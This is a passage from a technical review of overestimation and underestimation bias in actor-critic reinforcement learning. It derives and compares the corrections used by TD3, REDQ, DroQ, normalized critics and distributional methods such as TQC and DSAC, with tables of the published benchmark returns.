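The minimum is thus the mean minus half the gap. Half the gap is also the standard deviation of the pair, since each number lies exactly that far from the mean. For estimates of 10 and 14, the mean is 12, the standard deviation is 2 and the minimum is 10. Nauman and colleagues give the general form as the mean minus β standard deviations, where β sets the degree of pessimism. Clipping is the case β = 1, the plain mean is β = 0, and β = −1 would give the higher estimate. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by two. With the version that divides by one less than the number of critics, clipping corresponds to β = 0.71.)

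To find the average correction, suppose both critics' errors are normal with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ:

1. The gap A − B is normal with mean zero and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ).
2. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives 2σ√((1 − ρ)/π).
3. Half of that is the average correction, so the minimum is too low by σ√((1 − ρ)/π) on average.

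| Correlation ρ | Average shift |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56σ |
| 0.5 | −0.40σ |
| 0.9 | −0.18σ |
| 0.99 | −0.06σ |

He and Hou (2020), in *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, proved the result for independent critics. They also considered errors uniformly distributed between −δ and δ. Their formula gives a shift of −δ/3 for two critics, although they print −δ/2.

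In practice the actor pushes both estimates up. If each critic is too high by ε on average, the error of the minimum is

ε − σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

In *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021) derive a more general form that allows the critics to have different biases and variances. With ε = 0.3 and σ = 1, independent critics give a target that is 0.26 too low, while critics with a correlation of 0.9 give one that is 0.12 too high. The correction depends on how much the critics disagree, not on how far they overestimate, so it would match the bias only by chance. Saglam and colleagues expect the correlation between critics to be weak or moderate because TD3 delays its actor updates, but they don't measure it.

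The correction also varies between states. Suppose two states are both worth 10, and the critics' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first state and 5 in the second. The minimum then averages 9.4 in the first and 7.2 in the second. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this a benefit because it steers the policy towards states whose values the critics estimate with less error.

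### TD3's results in 2018

Fujimoto and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times for a million steps on seven simulated control tasks. These are the highest average returns on the four walking and running tasks:

| Task | TD3 | Retuned DDPG | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 | 8,577 | 1,795 | 2,347 |
| Hopper | 3,564 | 1,860 | 2,165 | 2,997 |
| Walker2d | 4,683 | 3,098 | 3,318 | 1,284 |
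| Ant | 4,372 | 889 | 1,083 | 655 |

These were the best results of their time, but the comparison with SAC was not quite fair because it used an early version without clipping and gave it one update per step instead of its usual four. On the three easier tasks, reaching for a point and balancing pendulums, TD3 was close to the best of the other algorithms.

To see what clipping contributed, Fujimoto and colleagues removed it from TD3, replaced it with each of the older double estimators, and added it by itself to their retuned DDPG. The figures are average returns at the end of training:

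| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double DQN instead of clipping | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Double Q-learning instead of clipping | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with clipping | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

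Clipping was the most important of TD3's three additions on every task except HalfCheetah. Removing it cut the return by 80% on Ant, 44% on Hopper and 43% on Walker2d, whereas removing either of the other two additions never cut it by more than 28%.

The Ant results fit the explanation that less overestimation helps. Double DQN reduces overestimation least and clipping reduces it most, and the returns rise in the same order. The HalfCheetah results don't fit, because the version with Double DQN beat TD3 and adding clipping to DDPG lowered its return by 23%.

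### Is underestimation safer?

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum may cause underestimation, but consider this "far preferable" to overestimation because the policy avoids undervalued actions and so doesn't spread their values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still argues similarly that underestimation may slow the policy's improvement, while overestimation can draw the actor towards actions that only look good.

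This is right about an isolated error. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9. If the critic values the worse one at 11, the actor switches to it and the target becomes 2 too high. If the critic values the worse one at 7, the actor's choice and the target don't change. If it values the better one at 8, the actor takes the other action and gets 1 less, but the target uses that action's correct value of 9.

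However, clipping also lowers the values of actions the policy chooses, because the target takes the minimum at the policy's own action. The downward shift therefore enters the targets, and bootstrapping passes it on. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a constant shift would add up to about −56 for independent critics and −18 at a correlation of 0.9. The policy wouldn't change if all values fell by the same amount, but they fall furthest where the critics disagree most. In TD3, the actor is trained on only the first critic, so it can also choose actions to which the second critic assigns low values.

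Measurements confirm that TD3 can underestimate for long periods. He and Hou compared its estimates with Monte Carlo returns every 5,000 steps on a version of Ant from the PyBullet physics simulator. Over ten runs, TD3 greatly overestimated at first and then underestimated persistently. Saglam and colleagues found the same pattern on six tasks, using 1,000 test episodes for each measurement. On Humanoid, Swimmer and BipedalWalker, the underestimation levelled off once the true values stopped rising. On Ant it kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that underestimation doesn't accumulate.

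He and Hou suggest that the early overestimation arises because the networks extend high values to states the agent hasn't yet visited. Both critics would tend to make that error, so taking the minimum would do little to correct it. As the agent gathers data in those states, the shared error shrinks and the downward shift from taking the minimum outweighs it.

### Corrections for TD3's underestimation

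He and Hou's algorithm, WD3, mixes the minimum with the mean:

β min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − β)(Q₁ + Q₂)/2.

This equals the mean minus β times half the gap, so β is the same pessimism setting as before. They used 0.45, which reduces the shift for independent critics from −0.56σ to −0.25σ. (Their pseudocode leaves out the mean. Anyone who copied it literally would multiply all future values by 0.45.) These are average returns over ten runs on PyBullet tasks:

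| β | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2,811 | 2,617 | 2,114 | 1,760 |
| 0.45 | 2,868 | 2,631 | 2,116 | 1,943 |
| 0.75 | 3,042 | 2,286 | 1,979 | 1,626 |
| 1 (TD3) | 2,742 | 2,359 | 1,851 | 1,674 |

A β of 0.45 beat TD3 by 5% to 16%. The best setting differed between tasks, and TD3's returns varied a lot from run to run, with standard deviations of 228 to 591.

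Saglam and colleagues wanted a correction with nothing to tune. Their algorithm, TCD3, trains three critics and uses

min[max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃].

The formula returns the lowest of the three estimates when the third critic's is the lowest, and the middle one otherwise, so estimates of 10, 14 and 12 give 12. When the three errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the third critic is the lowest one time in three. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest of three averages −0.85σ and the middle one averages zero, so the average shift is −0.28σ, exactly half of TD3's.

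TCD3's measured bias was negligible on some tasks and slightly more than half of TD3's on others, including Ant. TCD3 matched or beat TD3 on all 12 tasks tested. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses the problem in the same way and offers another correction with no parameter to tune.

For tasks with a limited set of actions, *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) sets β to 0 and averages SAC's two critics. On the Atari game Frostbite, the new version removed the underestimation, and its estimates rose quickly early in training. It also included a separate change called Q-clip, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (2024) lets the algorithm choose the direction of the bias during training instead of trying to remove it, on the grounds that either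 direction can help. One reason is that low estimates can discourage exploration, a problem that *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) attributes to both TD3 and SAC.

### Overestimation that survives clipping

Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that TD3 and SAC still overestimate. Their method, CWAC, keeps the minimum of two critics and adds more pessimism. Each critic outputs a standard deviation s as well as a value Q, and the algorithm replaces Q with

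Z = Q − |ε| s,

where ε is fresh normal noise with mean zero and variance 0.8. This lowers the estimate by 0.71 standard deviations on average. The target uses the lower of the two critics' Z values, and the actor also learns from Z.

CWAC then weights each transition by how reliable it seems. A transition with twice the average s counts half as much in training Q if the weighting exponent is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2. The paper gives both values in different places. Prioritized replay does nearly the opposite, because it favours transitions with large errors, which may just be noise.

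A second term in the loss pushes s down, but less strongly where the critic's error is large. Nothing in the published loss directly raises s when predictions are poor, so s may rank transitions by reliability without measuring how uncertain the critic is.

Gao and colleagues tested CWAC on 22 simulated tasks with ten seeds each:

| Average return | CWAC | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Gym tasks | 5,792 | 4,127 | 4,358 |
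| 4 PyBullet tasks | 2,680 | 1,947 | 2,036 |
| 12 DeepMind Control tasks | 698 | 456 | 479 |

It had the highest return of six algorithms on 18 of the 22 tasks. Training took 7.3 hours on HalfCheetah, compared with 6.6 for SAC and 5.1 for TD3.

They also plotted the critics' estimates minus the true returns during two million steps on the Gym tasks. SAC and TD3 had large, strongly fluctuating errors early in training, while CWAC's were smaller and smoother. The TD3 result agrees with the early overestimation measured by He and Hou and by Saglam and colleagues. The SAC curves are harder to interpret because the paper defines the true value as an ordinary discounted return, while SAC's critic also counts entropy bonuses.

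The higher returns don't come from pessimism alone, since performance on Walker2d dropped noticeably when Gao and colleagues turned off the weighting by uncertainty. Noise variances between 0.6 and 1.2 worked well, but 1.4 made training unstable. They warn that too much pessimism can make the agent prefer a worse action, but their numerical example doesn't show this. Two actions worth 1 and 2 have estimates of 1.01 and 2.1. Deducting 0.01 and 0.5 leaves 1 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks higher. The second deduction would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order.

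Another experiment added a random bonus, averaging 1, to the reward once every 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, bonuses at that rate raise the value of an endless task by about 2. Clipping does not prevent this increase, because both critics learn from the same stored rewards. SAC's returns fell on HalfCheetah and Ant but rose on Hopper, perhaps because the higher estimates encouraged exploration. CWAC's returns hardly changed on any of the three tasks, although its value errors grew considerably on all of them.

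## Critic ensembles and frequent updates

Clipped double Q-learning takes the lower of two critics' estimates. With a larger ensemble, a designer can average the estimates, which reduces noise, or take the minimum over more critics, which lowers the resulting estimate further. These choices matter most when an agent makes many updates for each step in the environment, because value errors can then grow faster than new data correct them.

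### Averaging before the maximum

If K critics have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ/√K. For normal errors and equally good actions, the bias from taking the maximum of the averaged estimates shrinks by the same factor. With four such actions and σ = 1, a single critic's highest estimate is too high by 1.03 on average. Averaging four critics before taking the maximum reduces this to 0.51, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.26. If each critic took its own maximum first, the average of those maxima would still be too high by 1.03.

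Training K networks costs K times as much. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, avoid this by averaging the last K delayed copies of a single network:

y = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′; θ₁⁻) + … + Q(s′, a′; θ_K⁻)]/K.

Each target requires K passes through a network, but the algorithm still trains only one.

In theory, averaging K past copies of one network reduces variance more than averaging K networks trained in parallel. Anschel and colleagues analysed a chain of states with no rewards and no choice of actions, where every fit to the targets adds a fresh random error. Both methods divide the variance from the current state's error by K. Parallel networks do the same for later states' errors, but past copies reduce those further because they learned from targets that were already averages. With K = 5, the variance from the next state's error falls to 13.6% of its original size with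 past copies, compared with 20% with parallel networks.

The analysis assumes that errors in successive copies are uncorrelated. This is doubtful, because each copy starts from the previous one and DQN replaces only 1% of its replay buffer in between. Still, averaging past copies overestimated less than parallel networks on a small grid task, and it raised scores on all three Atari games tested:

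| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 | 382 | 382 | not reported |
| Seaquest | 3,775 | 5,740 | 9,962 | 10,475 |
| Asterix | 196 | 6,960 | 8,008 | 8,365 |

The value estimates fell as K rose. Training also became more consistent. On Breakout, the standard deviation of scores across seven runs fell from 125 to 20 with K = 5.

### Maxmin Q-learning

Averaging a finite number of noisy critics leaves some noise, so the maximum remains too high. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-Learning*, lower the estimates instead. Their algorithm takes the lowest of N estimates for each action, and then the highest of these minima:

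y = r + γ max over a′ of [min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)].

They derive the bias for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and ε:

1. Write each error as ε(1 − 2u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. A high u means a low estimate.
2. For one action, the lowest of the N estimates has the highest u. This highest u is below a given number x with probability xᴺ.
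3. The maximum then picks the action whose highest u is smallest. For that action, it exceeds x with probability (1 − xᴺ)ᵐ.
4. Adding up this probability over all x from 0 to 1 gives the average value of u for the chosen estimate, t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × m/(m + 1/N).

The result is

bias in the target = γε(1 − 2t).

With one critic, t is 1/(m + 1), which gives Thrun and Schwartz's formula. With four actions and two critics, t = 24/(1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5 × 4.5) = 0.41, so the bias is 0.19γε. A third critic raises t to 0.53 and makes the bias negative. In units of γε, the biases are:

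| Critics | 2 actions | 4 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.24 | 0.00 |

The best number of critics therefore depends on how many actions are about equally good, which varies between states.

The table also keeps ε fixed. If N critics split a fixed amount of data, each one learns from less, and ε grows in proportion to √N. Lan and colleagues show that the minimum then has lower variance than a single estimate trained on all the data only if there are at least eight critics. But with eight critics, the formula gives zero bias only for about 158 equally good actions. Splitting the data therefore makes it hard to get both lower variance and zero bias.

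Lan and colleagues added random noise to the rewards in Mountain Car, where an agent has to drive a weak car up a hill in as few steps as possible. With little noise, Maxmin, Q-learning, Double Q-learning and averaging performed about equally well. With more noise, Maxmin was much more stable than the others. A deep version of Maxmin, with the number of critics tuned between two and nine, also matched or beat the other methods on seven small games. On two of the games, more critics slowed early learning but led to better final scores.

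### Why frequent updates make value errors worse

The update-to-data ratio is the number of updates per environment step. SAC normally uses a ratio of 1. A higher ratio gets more learning from each step, which is useful when data are hard to collect, as on a real robot. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) points out that if the extra updates are applied only to the critic, its estimates can also become more accurate before the actor next changes.

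However, the critic reuses the same data more often. Suppose an agent has 5,000 stored transitions and trains on batches of 256. At a ratio of 1, it uses each of them about 47 times on average over the next 1,000 steps. At a ratio of 20, it uses each about 930 times, so the critic has many more chances to fit the noise in them. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that this overfitting increases with the ratio, and that smaller batches reduce it.

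Bootstrapping adds to the problem. If each update moves the delayed critic 0.5% of the way towards the current one, one update per environment step passes on 0.5% of a new error, while twenty pass on 9.5%. Errors therefore spread through the targets in far fewer environment steps, and the agent collects less new data to correct them. The danger is greatest early in training, when the agent has little data.

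### REDQ step by step

REDQ, which Chen and colleagues designed for high update ratios, combines averaging with a minimum. It starts with ten critics that have different random weights, each with a delayed copy, and collects 5,000 transitions by acting at random. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take one action with the current actor and store the transition.
2. Draw 256 stored transitions, and pick two of the ten critics at random.
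3. For each transition, sample a next action a′ from the actor and compute y = r + γ {min[Qᵢ⁻(s′, a′), Qⱼ⁻(s′, a′)] − T ln π(a′ | s′)}, where i and j are the two critics picked.
4. Move all ten critics towards this target, then move each delayed copy 0.5% of the way towards its critic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run twenty times.
6. Adjust the actor once, to raise the average of all ten critics' estimates plus the entropy bonus.

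With two critics and one update per step, this would be almost the same as SAC, except that SAC's actor uses the lower of the two estimates instead of their average.

The actor benefits most directly from averaging the critics. If their errors were independent, the error of a ten-critic average would have about a third of the standard deviation of a single critic's error, so the actor would have smaller overestimates to exploit.

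### Separate controls for bias and variance

In Maxmin, adding critics changes both the bias and the variance. Chen and colleagues prove that REDQ can control them separately. Let N be the number of critics and M the number that enter the minimum. Their theorem makes four statements about the average bias of a new target:

- It does not depend on N.
- With M = 1, it is zero or positive.
- It never rises as M grows.
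- If the errors have an upper limit, a large enough M makes it negative.

The first statement holds because the critics' errors are independent and follow the same distribution, so any M critics give the same average result as any other M. With four equally good actions and uniform errors, taking the minimum over two critics gives a bias of 0.19γε whether the ensemble has two members or a hundred.

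The theorem assumes that values are stored in tables, that the target includes a maximum over a finite set of actions, and that the errors average zero, though they need not be uniform. REDQ uses neural networks instead of tables and an actor instead of the maximum, and its critics' errors need not average zero, so the theorem explains the design but doesn't guarantee the result.

Instead of picking one pair of critics at random, the algorithm could average the minimum over every possible pair. In a second theorem, Chen and colleagues show that the variance of this averaged target approaches zero as N grows. Ten critics form 45 pairs, but the algorithm can compute the average by sorting the ten estimates and giving the lowest a weight of 9/45, the next 8/45, and so on down to zero for the highest.

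This version removes the randomness of the draw. It learned much more slowly on Ant and did somewhat worse on Hopper, but it did about as well on Humanoid and slightly better on Walker2d. Chen and colleagues suggest that some randomness in the targets may reduce overfitting or help exploration.

### REDQ's results

Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with SAC, which takes the minimum of two critics, and with an ensemble that averages ten critics, all at twenty updates per step. REDQ outperformed both on all four tasks they tested, and the spread of its bias stayed close to zero for most of training. On Ant and Humanoid, the averaging ensemble had a smaller spread than SAC and learned faster.

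On Ant, SAC improved slightly at 5 and 10 updates per step but became much worse at 20, as its bias grew larger and less even. REDQ performed best at 20, and its bias hardly changed with the update ratio. As few as five critics made learning much more stable. Taking the minimum over two critics gave the best overall results, while taking it over too many made the values so low that the agent struggled to learn.

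Maxmin had the same problem with more than three critics, although Lan and colleagues had used as many as nine. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the high-dimensional continuous action spaces in their tasks. The update ratio may also have contributed, because a negative bias has less chance to build up with the one update per step that Lan and colleagues made than with the twenty that Chen and colleagues made.

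REDQ was also competitive with MBPO, a leading algorithm at the time that learns a model of the environment and trains on a mixture of real and predicted transitions. These are average returns over five runs, with one update per step for SAC and twenty for the other two:

| Task | Environment steps | SAC | MBPO | REDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 125,000 | 2,404 | 3,131 | 3,517 |
| Walker2d | 300,000 | 2,556 | 3,537 | 4,589 |
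| Ant | 300,000 | 2,485 | 5,774 | 5,369 |
| Humanoid | 300,000 | 1,633 | 4,199 | 4,674 |

REDQ led MBPO on Ant after 150,000 steps, but MBPO finished ahead. MBPO took about 75% longer to run than REDQ. REDQ reached a return of 5,000 on Ant after 153,000 steps, while SAC took 771,000.

REDQ is stable partly because it updates its actor less often than its critics. When the actor was updated after every critic update, the bias became larger and more uneven, especially for SAC. SAC's returns always fell, whereas REDQ's fell on Hopper and Humanoid but rose slightly on Walker2d and Ant.

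### Why more critics bring less and less

All ten REDQ critics train on the same batches and targets, so they differ mainly because of their initial weights. As with two clipped critics, a larger ensemble cannot remove an error that all its members share.

Partly shared errors limit the benefit too. If each pair of critics has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

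At a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten critics reduces the variance to 55% of a single critic's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. Shared training also makes disagreement between critics a less reliable sign of error, and some algorithms use that disagreement to guide exploration.

Computation time also rises with the size of the ensemble. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) timed one environment step and its twenty updates on Humanoid. SAC took 0.89 seconds and REDQ took 2.40 seconds, nearly all of which REDQ spent training the critics.

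### Two critics with dropout

DroQ, an algorithm by Hiraoka and colleagues, replaces REDQ's ten critics with two that use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network each time the network computes an estimate. Each critic's estimates therefore vary slightly, somewhat as if they came from randomly drawn members of an ensemble. DroQ also adds layer normalization and takes the lower of the two critics' estimates.

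DroQ took 0.99 seconds per step on Humanoid, less than half REDQ's time. It learned about as fast as REDQ on Walker2d and Ant, faster on Hopper and slightly more slowly on Humanoid. Its bias stayed closer to zero than SAC's on all four tasks. An older method with a single dropout critic and no layer normalization learned much more slowly on every task except Hopper, so dropout alone was not enough.

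Özalp nevertheless uses a single critic, with a target that is deliberately pessimistic where returns are more random. This saves the computation a second critic would need, but in some environments the single critic needs dropout or similar regularization to learn stably.

### When values diverge on familiar data

Nikishin and colleagues argued in 2022 that frequent updates make an agent overfit to its first experiences and damage its later learning, a problem they called primacy bias. They proposed periodically resetting the networks and retraining them from the replay buffer. Resets often work, but performance drops after each one and the agent has to repeat earlier training.

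In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on a task where a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions, trained SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates without new data, and then resumed normal training. The value estimates started at a reasonable level and grew to extreme values, even for the states and actions in the data, where an overfitted critic should at least be accurate.

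With more of these initial updates, the agent took longer to recover, though many runs eventually learned. The same kind of divergence occurred in ordinary training on a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step, and it could begin at any point in training.

To find the cause, Hussing and colleagues penalized the actor for departing from the stored actions. The divergence became much smaller but didn't disappear. They conclude that it probably starts with overestimated values for untried actions. The optimizer then amplifies the error, because each change to the network also depends on earlier gradients. Using the lower of two critics' estimates did not prevent the divergence, and weight decay and dropout only partly reduced it.

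Their remedy changes the network. A critic's last layer multiplies a list of features φ by weights w and adds up the results. Hussing and colleagues first divide the features by their length:

Q = w · φ/‖φ‖.

For example, features of (3, 4) have a length of 5, so dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). Since the rescaled features always have length 1, the magnitude of the estimate cannot exceed the length of w. The earlier layers can no longer inflate the values by producing larger features, but the last layer can still learn large values if the data require them.

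With this change, the values stayed realistic in the finger experiment, and the agent began learning immediately. Across 15 tasks, SAC with the normalized critic and eight updates per step performed about as well on average as ordinary SAC with resets and 32 updates per step. On simulated dog tasks, SAC with resets did no better than random actions, but SAC with the normalized critic learned well even at one update per step.

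Performance still fell slightly when the ratio rose from 8 to 32, but resetting only the actor recovered much of the loss. On a hopping task, a single normalized critic did better than two, probably because taking the minimum of two critics made the values too low. In some other environments, a single critic was unstable, so normalization doesn't replace the correction for maximization bias.

### Normalized networks since 2025

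Later methods often normalize more of the network instead of adding critics. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) studied CrossQ, a variant of SAC that rescales the signals inside its networks using their mean and variance over each batch. At five updates per environment step, CrossQ learned unreliably and its weights grew quickly. Because of the rescaling, doubling a layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradients, so each update changes the network less as the weights grow.

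Palenicek and colleagues therefore reset the length of the weights in the first two layers to 1 after every update. They also restored the target networks, which the original CrossQ had dropped. With two critics and five updates per step, the new version was competitive with BRO, which makes ten updates per step and resets its networks. It used about 600,000 parameters, compared with BRO's 5 million.

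They also questioned whether the spread of the bias explains learning performance, as Chen and colleagues had argued. On a task where a simulated dog has to stand, CrossQ with five updates had a small spread but still learned unreliably. This comparison covered only three tasks, with five episodes per measurement, but it shows that a small spread in the bias is not enough for good learning.

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, which normalizes both weights and features to length 1, scales the rewards and uses a distributional critic. Without resets, its average score on 57 tasks was 0.848 at one update per step, 0.892 at two and 0.911 at eight. A version that kept the reward scaling and distributional critic but dropped the normalization did not improve with more updates per step. The gain from two to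 eight updates is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so most of the measurable benefit came from the second update.

More frequent updates also draw on the same computing budget as larger networks. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that high update ratios reduce the largest batch size that works well, while larger networks increase it. The best update ratio therefore has to be chosen together with batch size and network size.

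Double estimation remains important in some newer designs. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), average values quickly diverged without it when the agent made more than one update per step. According to *R2R2* (2026), heavy data reuse can also degrade the features a network learns, a separate problem that neither ensembles nor most changes to the network address directly.

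## Distributional and quantile critics

An ordinary critic predicts a single number for each action, the expected return. A distributional critic predicts the distribution of returns, whose mean serves as the Q-value. Suppose one action always earns 50 and another earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. An ordinary critic gives both a value of 50, while a distributional critic also shows that the second action's returns vary. Having the distribution gives designers another way to lower value estimates, because they can discard the highest predicted returns before taking the mean.

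### Quantile atoms and fixed bins

A distributional critic's target is a distribution, r + γZ(s′, a′), where Z(s′, a′) is the predicted distribution of returns from the next state and action. Critics represent these distributions in two common ways.

A quantile critic outputs M numbers, called atoms, each standing for an equal share of the probability. With five atoms, they estimate the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the return. QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains them with an asymmetric loss. For an atom θ at fraction τ and a target y, the loss is

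τ(y − θ) if y is above θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − y) if y is below it.

For an atom that estimates the 90th percentile, a target 10 above it gives a loss of 9 and a target 10 below it gives a loss of 1. Training therefore moves the atom to a point where about 90% of the targets lie below it.

A categorical critic, such as C51 (Bellemare et al., 2017), fixes the positions of the atoms in advance and outputs a probability for each. Discounting and adding the reward usually move the target's atoms off these positions, so C51 splits each atom's probability between the two nearest fixed positions. If the positions are whole numbers, it assigns 70% of the probability of an atom at 2.3 to 2 and 30% to 3. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy, −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, where qᵢ are the target probabilities and pᵢ the predicted ones.

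Atoms with fixed positions require a specified range of possible returns, while quantile atoms can move anywhere. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses both kinds of atoms in actor-critic algorithms, and the actor always uses only the mean of the distribution.

### Randomness and lack of data

The spread of a return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment and the policy, which more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data and shrinks as the agent learns. Maximization bias arises from errors in the estimates, so epistemic uncertainty is the more obvious guide to it.

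A single distributional critic can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), the variance of a learned return distribution converges to the aleatoric part. To measure the epistemic part, researchers usually train several distributional critics and compare their predictions. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calculates the standard deviation across critics separately for each quantile. If one critic predicts quantile values of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and another predicts 9, 10, 11, 26 and 28, the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 7.5 and 8, so the critics differ much more about good outcomes than about poor ones.

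### Truncated Quantile Critics step by step

Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC) trims the highest atoms from the target. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, built it on SAC, with five critics of 25 atoms each. For each stored transition, the algorithm does the following:

1. Sample a next action a′ from the actor, and get 25 atoms for it from the delayed copy of each critic.
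2. Pool all 125 atoms and sort them.
3. Drop the highest ones. The usual setting is two per critic, so ten atoms, or 8% of the pool.
4. Turn each remaining atom z into a target: r + γ[z − T ln π(a′ | s′)].
5. Train every atom of every critic on all 115 targets with a smoothed version of the quantile loss.
6. Adjust the actor to raise the mean of all 125 atoms for its own action, plus the entropy bonus.

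The actor uses the untruncated mean because the critics have already learned from truncated targets, and trimming their predictions again would lower the values twice.

Pooling before trimming matters when one critic is far too optimistic. With the two critics above, whose means are 10 and 16.8, the possible rules give:

| Rule | Atoms dropped | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | none | 13.4 |
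| TQC: drop the top two of the pool | 26, 28 | 10.0 |
| Drop the top one of each critic | 12, 28 | 11.75 |

TQC drops both atoms from the second critic, while trimming each critic separately leaves the 26 in the target. In real training runs, the critic that lost the most atoms in a given state accounted for 35% of those dropped, on average, and the critic that lost the fewest accounted for 9%. Averaged over the replay buffer, the critics' shares were almost equal, so no critic overestimated values everywhere.

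Kuznetsov and colleagues wanted finer control over overestimation than taking the minimum over an ensemble allows, since that method can be adjusted only by adding or removing whole critics. Trimming the highest quantiles also works with a single critic.

### TQC's results in 2020

The first test had one state and a range of actions from −1 to 1. The average reward followed a wave whose highest peak was at an action of about 0.31, and each sampled reward included normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. (The printed formula contains a cosine, but the listed peaks fit a sine.) The critics learned from 50 evenly spaced actions with one sampled reward each, so positive noise could make an action look better than it was.

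Over 100 repetitions, TQC had less bias and more even errors than averaging 3 to 50 critics or taking the minimum of 2 to 10. Smaller errors also coincided with better action choices. However, the noise was equally large for every action, so trimming lowered all the values by similar amounts and barely affected their ranking. A task with both risky and safe actions would have been harder for TQC.

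On five simulated movement tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, TQC had the best average returns of the algorithms compared, over ten runs each:

| Task | TD3 | SAC | TQC | Atoms dropped per critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,310 | 2,860 | 3,710 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,120 | 12,410 | 18,090 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 5,110 | 5,760 | 7,030 | 2 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 6,160 | 8,010 | 2 |
| Humanoid | 5,400 | 7,760 | 9,540 | 2 |

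TQC did best on HalfCheetah when it dropped no quantiles, so truncation can't explain its lead there. TQC also had more and larger critics than SAC. When Kuznetsov and colleagues added the changes one at a time on Humanoid and Walker2d, larger networks did not reliably help, but predicting quantiles and using five critics instead of two did. Pooling the critics' quantiles before trimming them worked best on Humanoid, while trimming each critic's quantiles first seemed better on Walker2d.

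The number of atoms dropped in truncated quantile critics (TQC) was chosen separately for each task using extra runs, a practical weakness that later methods try to address by adjusting the number automatically. Changing how many critics SAC took the minimum over did not improve on its published results, so tuning alone does not account for TQC's advantage. TQC was also slower than SAC, taking about 37 seconds per 1,000 steps on Humanoid compared with 11.

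### Does learning a distribution reduce overestimation by itself?

Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, claim that it does, without any trimming or second critic. Their algorithm, DSAC, has a critic that outputs the mean Q and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution of returns. The derivation compares how much bias one update adds:

1. An ordinary update with learning rate β changes the estimate by about β(y − Q)‖∇Q‖², where ∇Q is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the network's parameters.
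2. If errors raise the next state's maximum by δ on average, the target is too high by γδ. The update therefore adds a bias of Δ = βγδ‖∇Q‖².
3. DSAC instead minimizes ln σ + (y − Q)²/(2σ²), which makes the target more probable under the predicted distribution. The gradient for Q now contains (y − Q)/σ² in place of y − Q.
4. The bias added by one update is therefore Δ/σ².

With σ = 2, one update adds a quarter as much bias. The derivation assumes that errors average zero and do not depend on the state, action or parameters, that the learning rate is small, and that separate functions predict Q and σ. It also leaves out entropy bonuses. Duan and colleagues show that, once the true values have settled, σ tends to grow where returns are random or estimates have large errors, so updates become smaller there.

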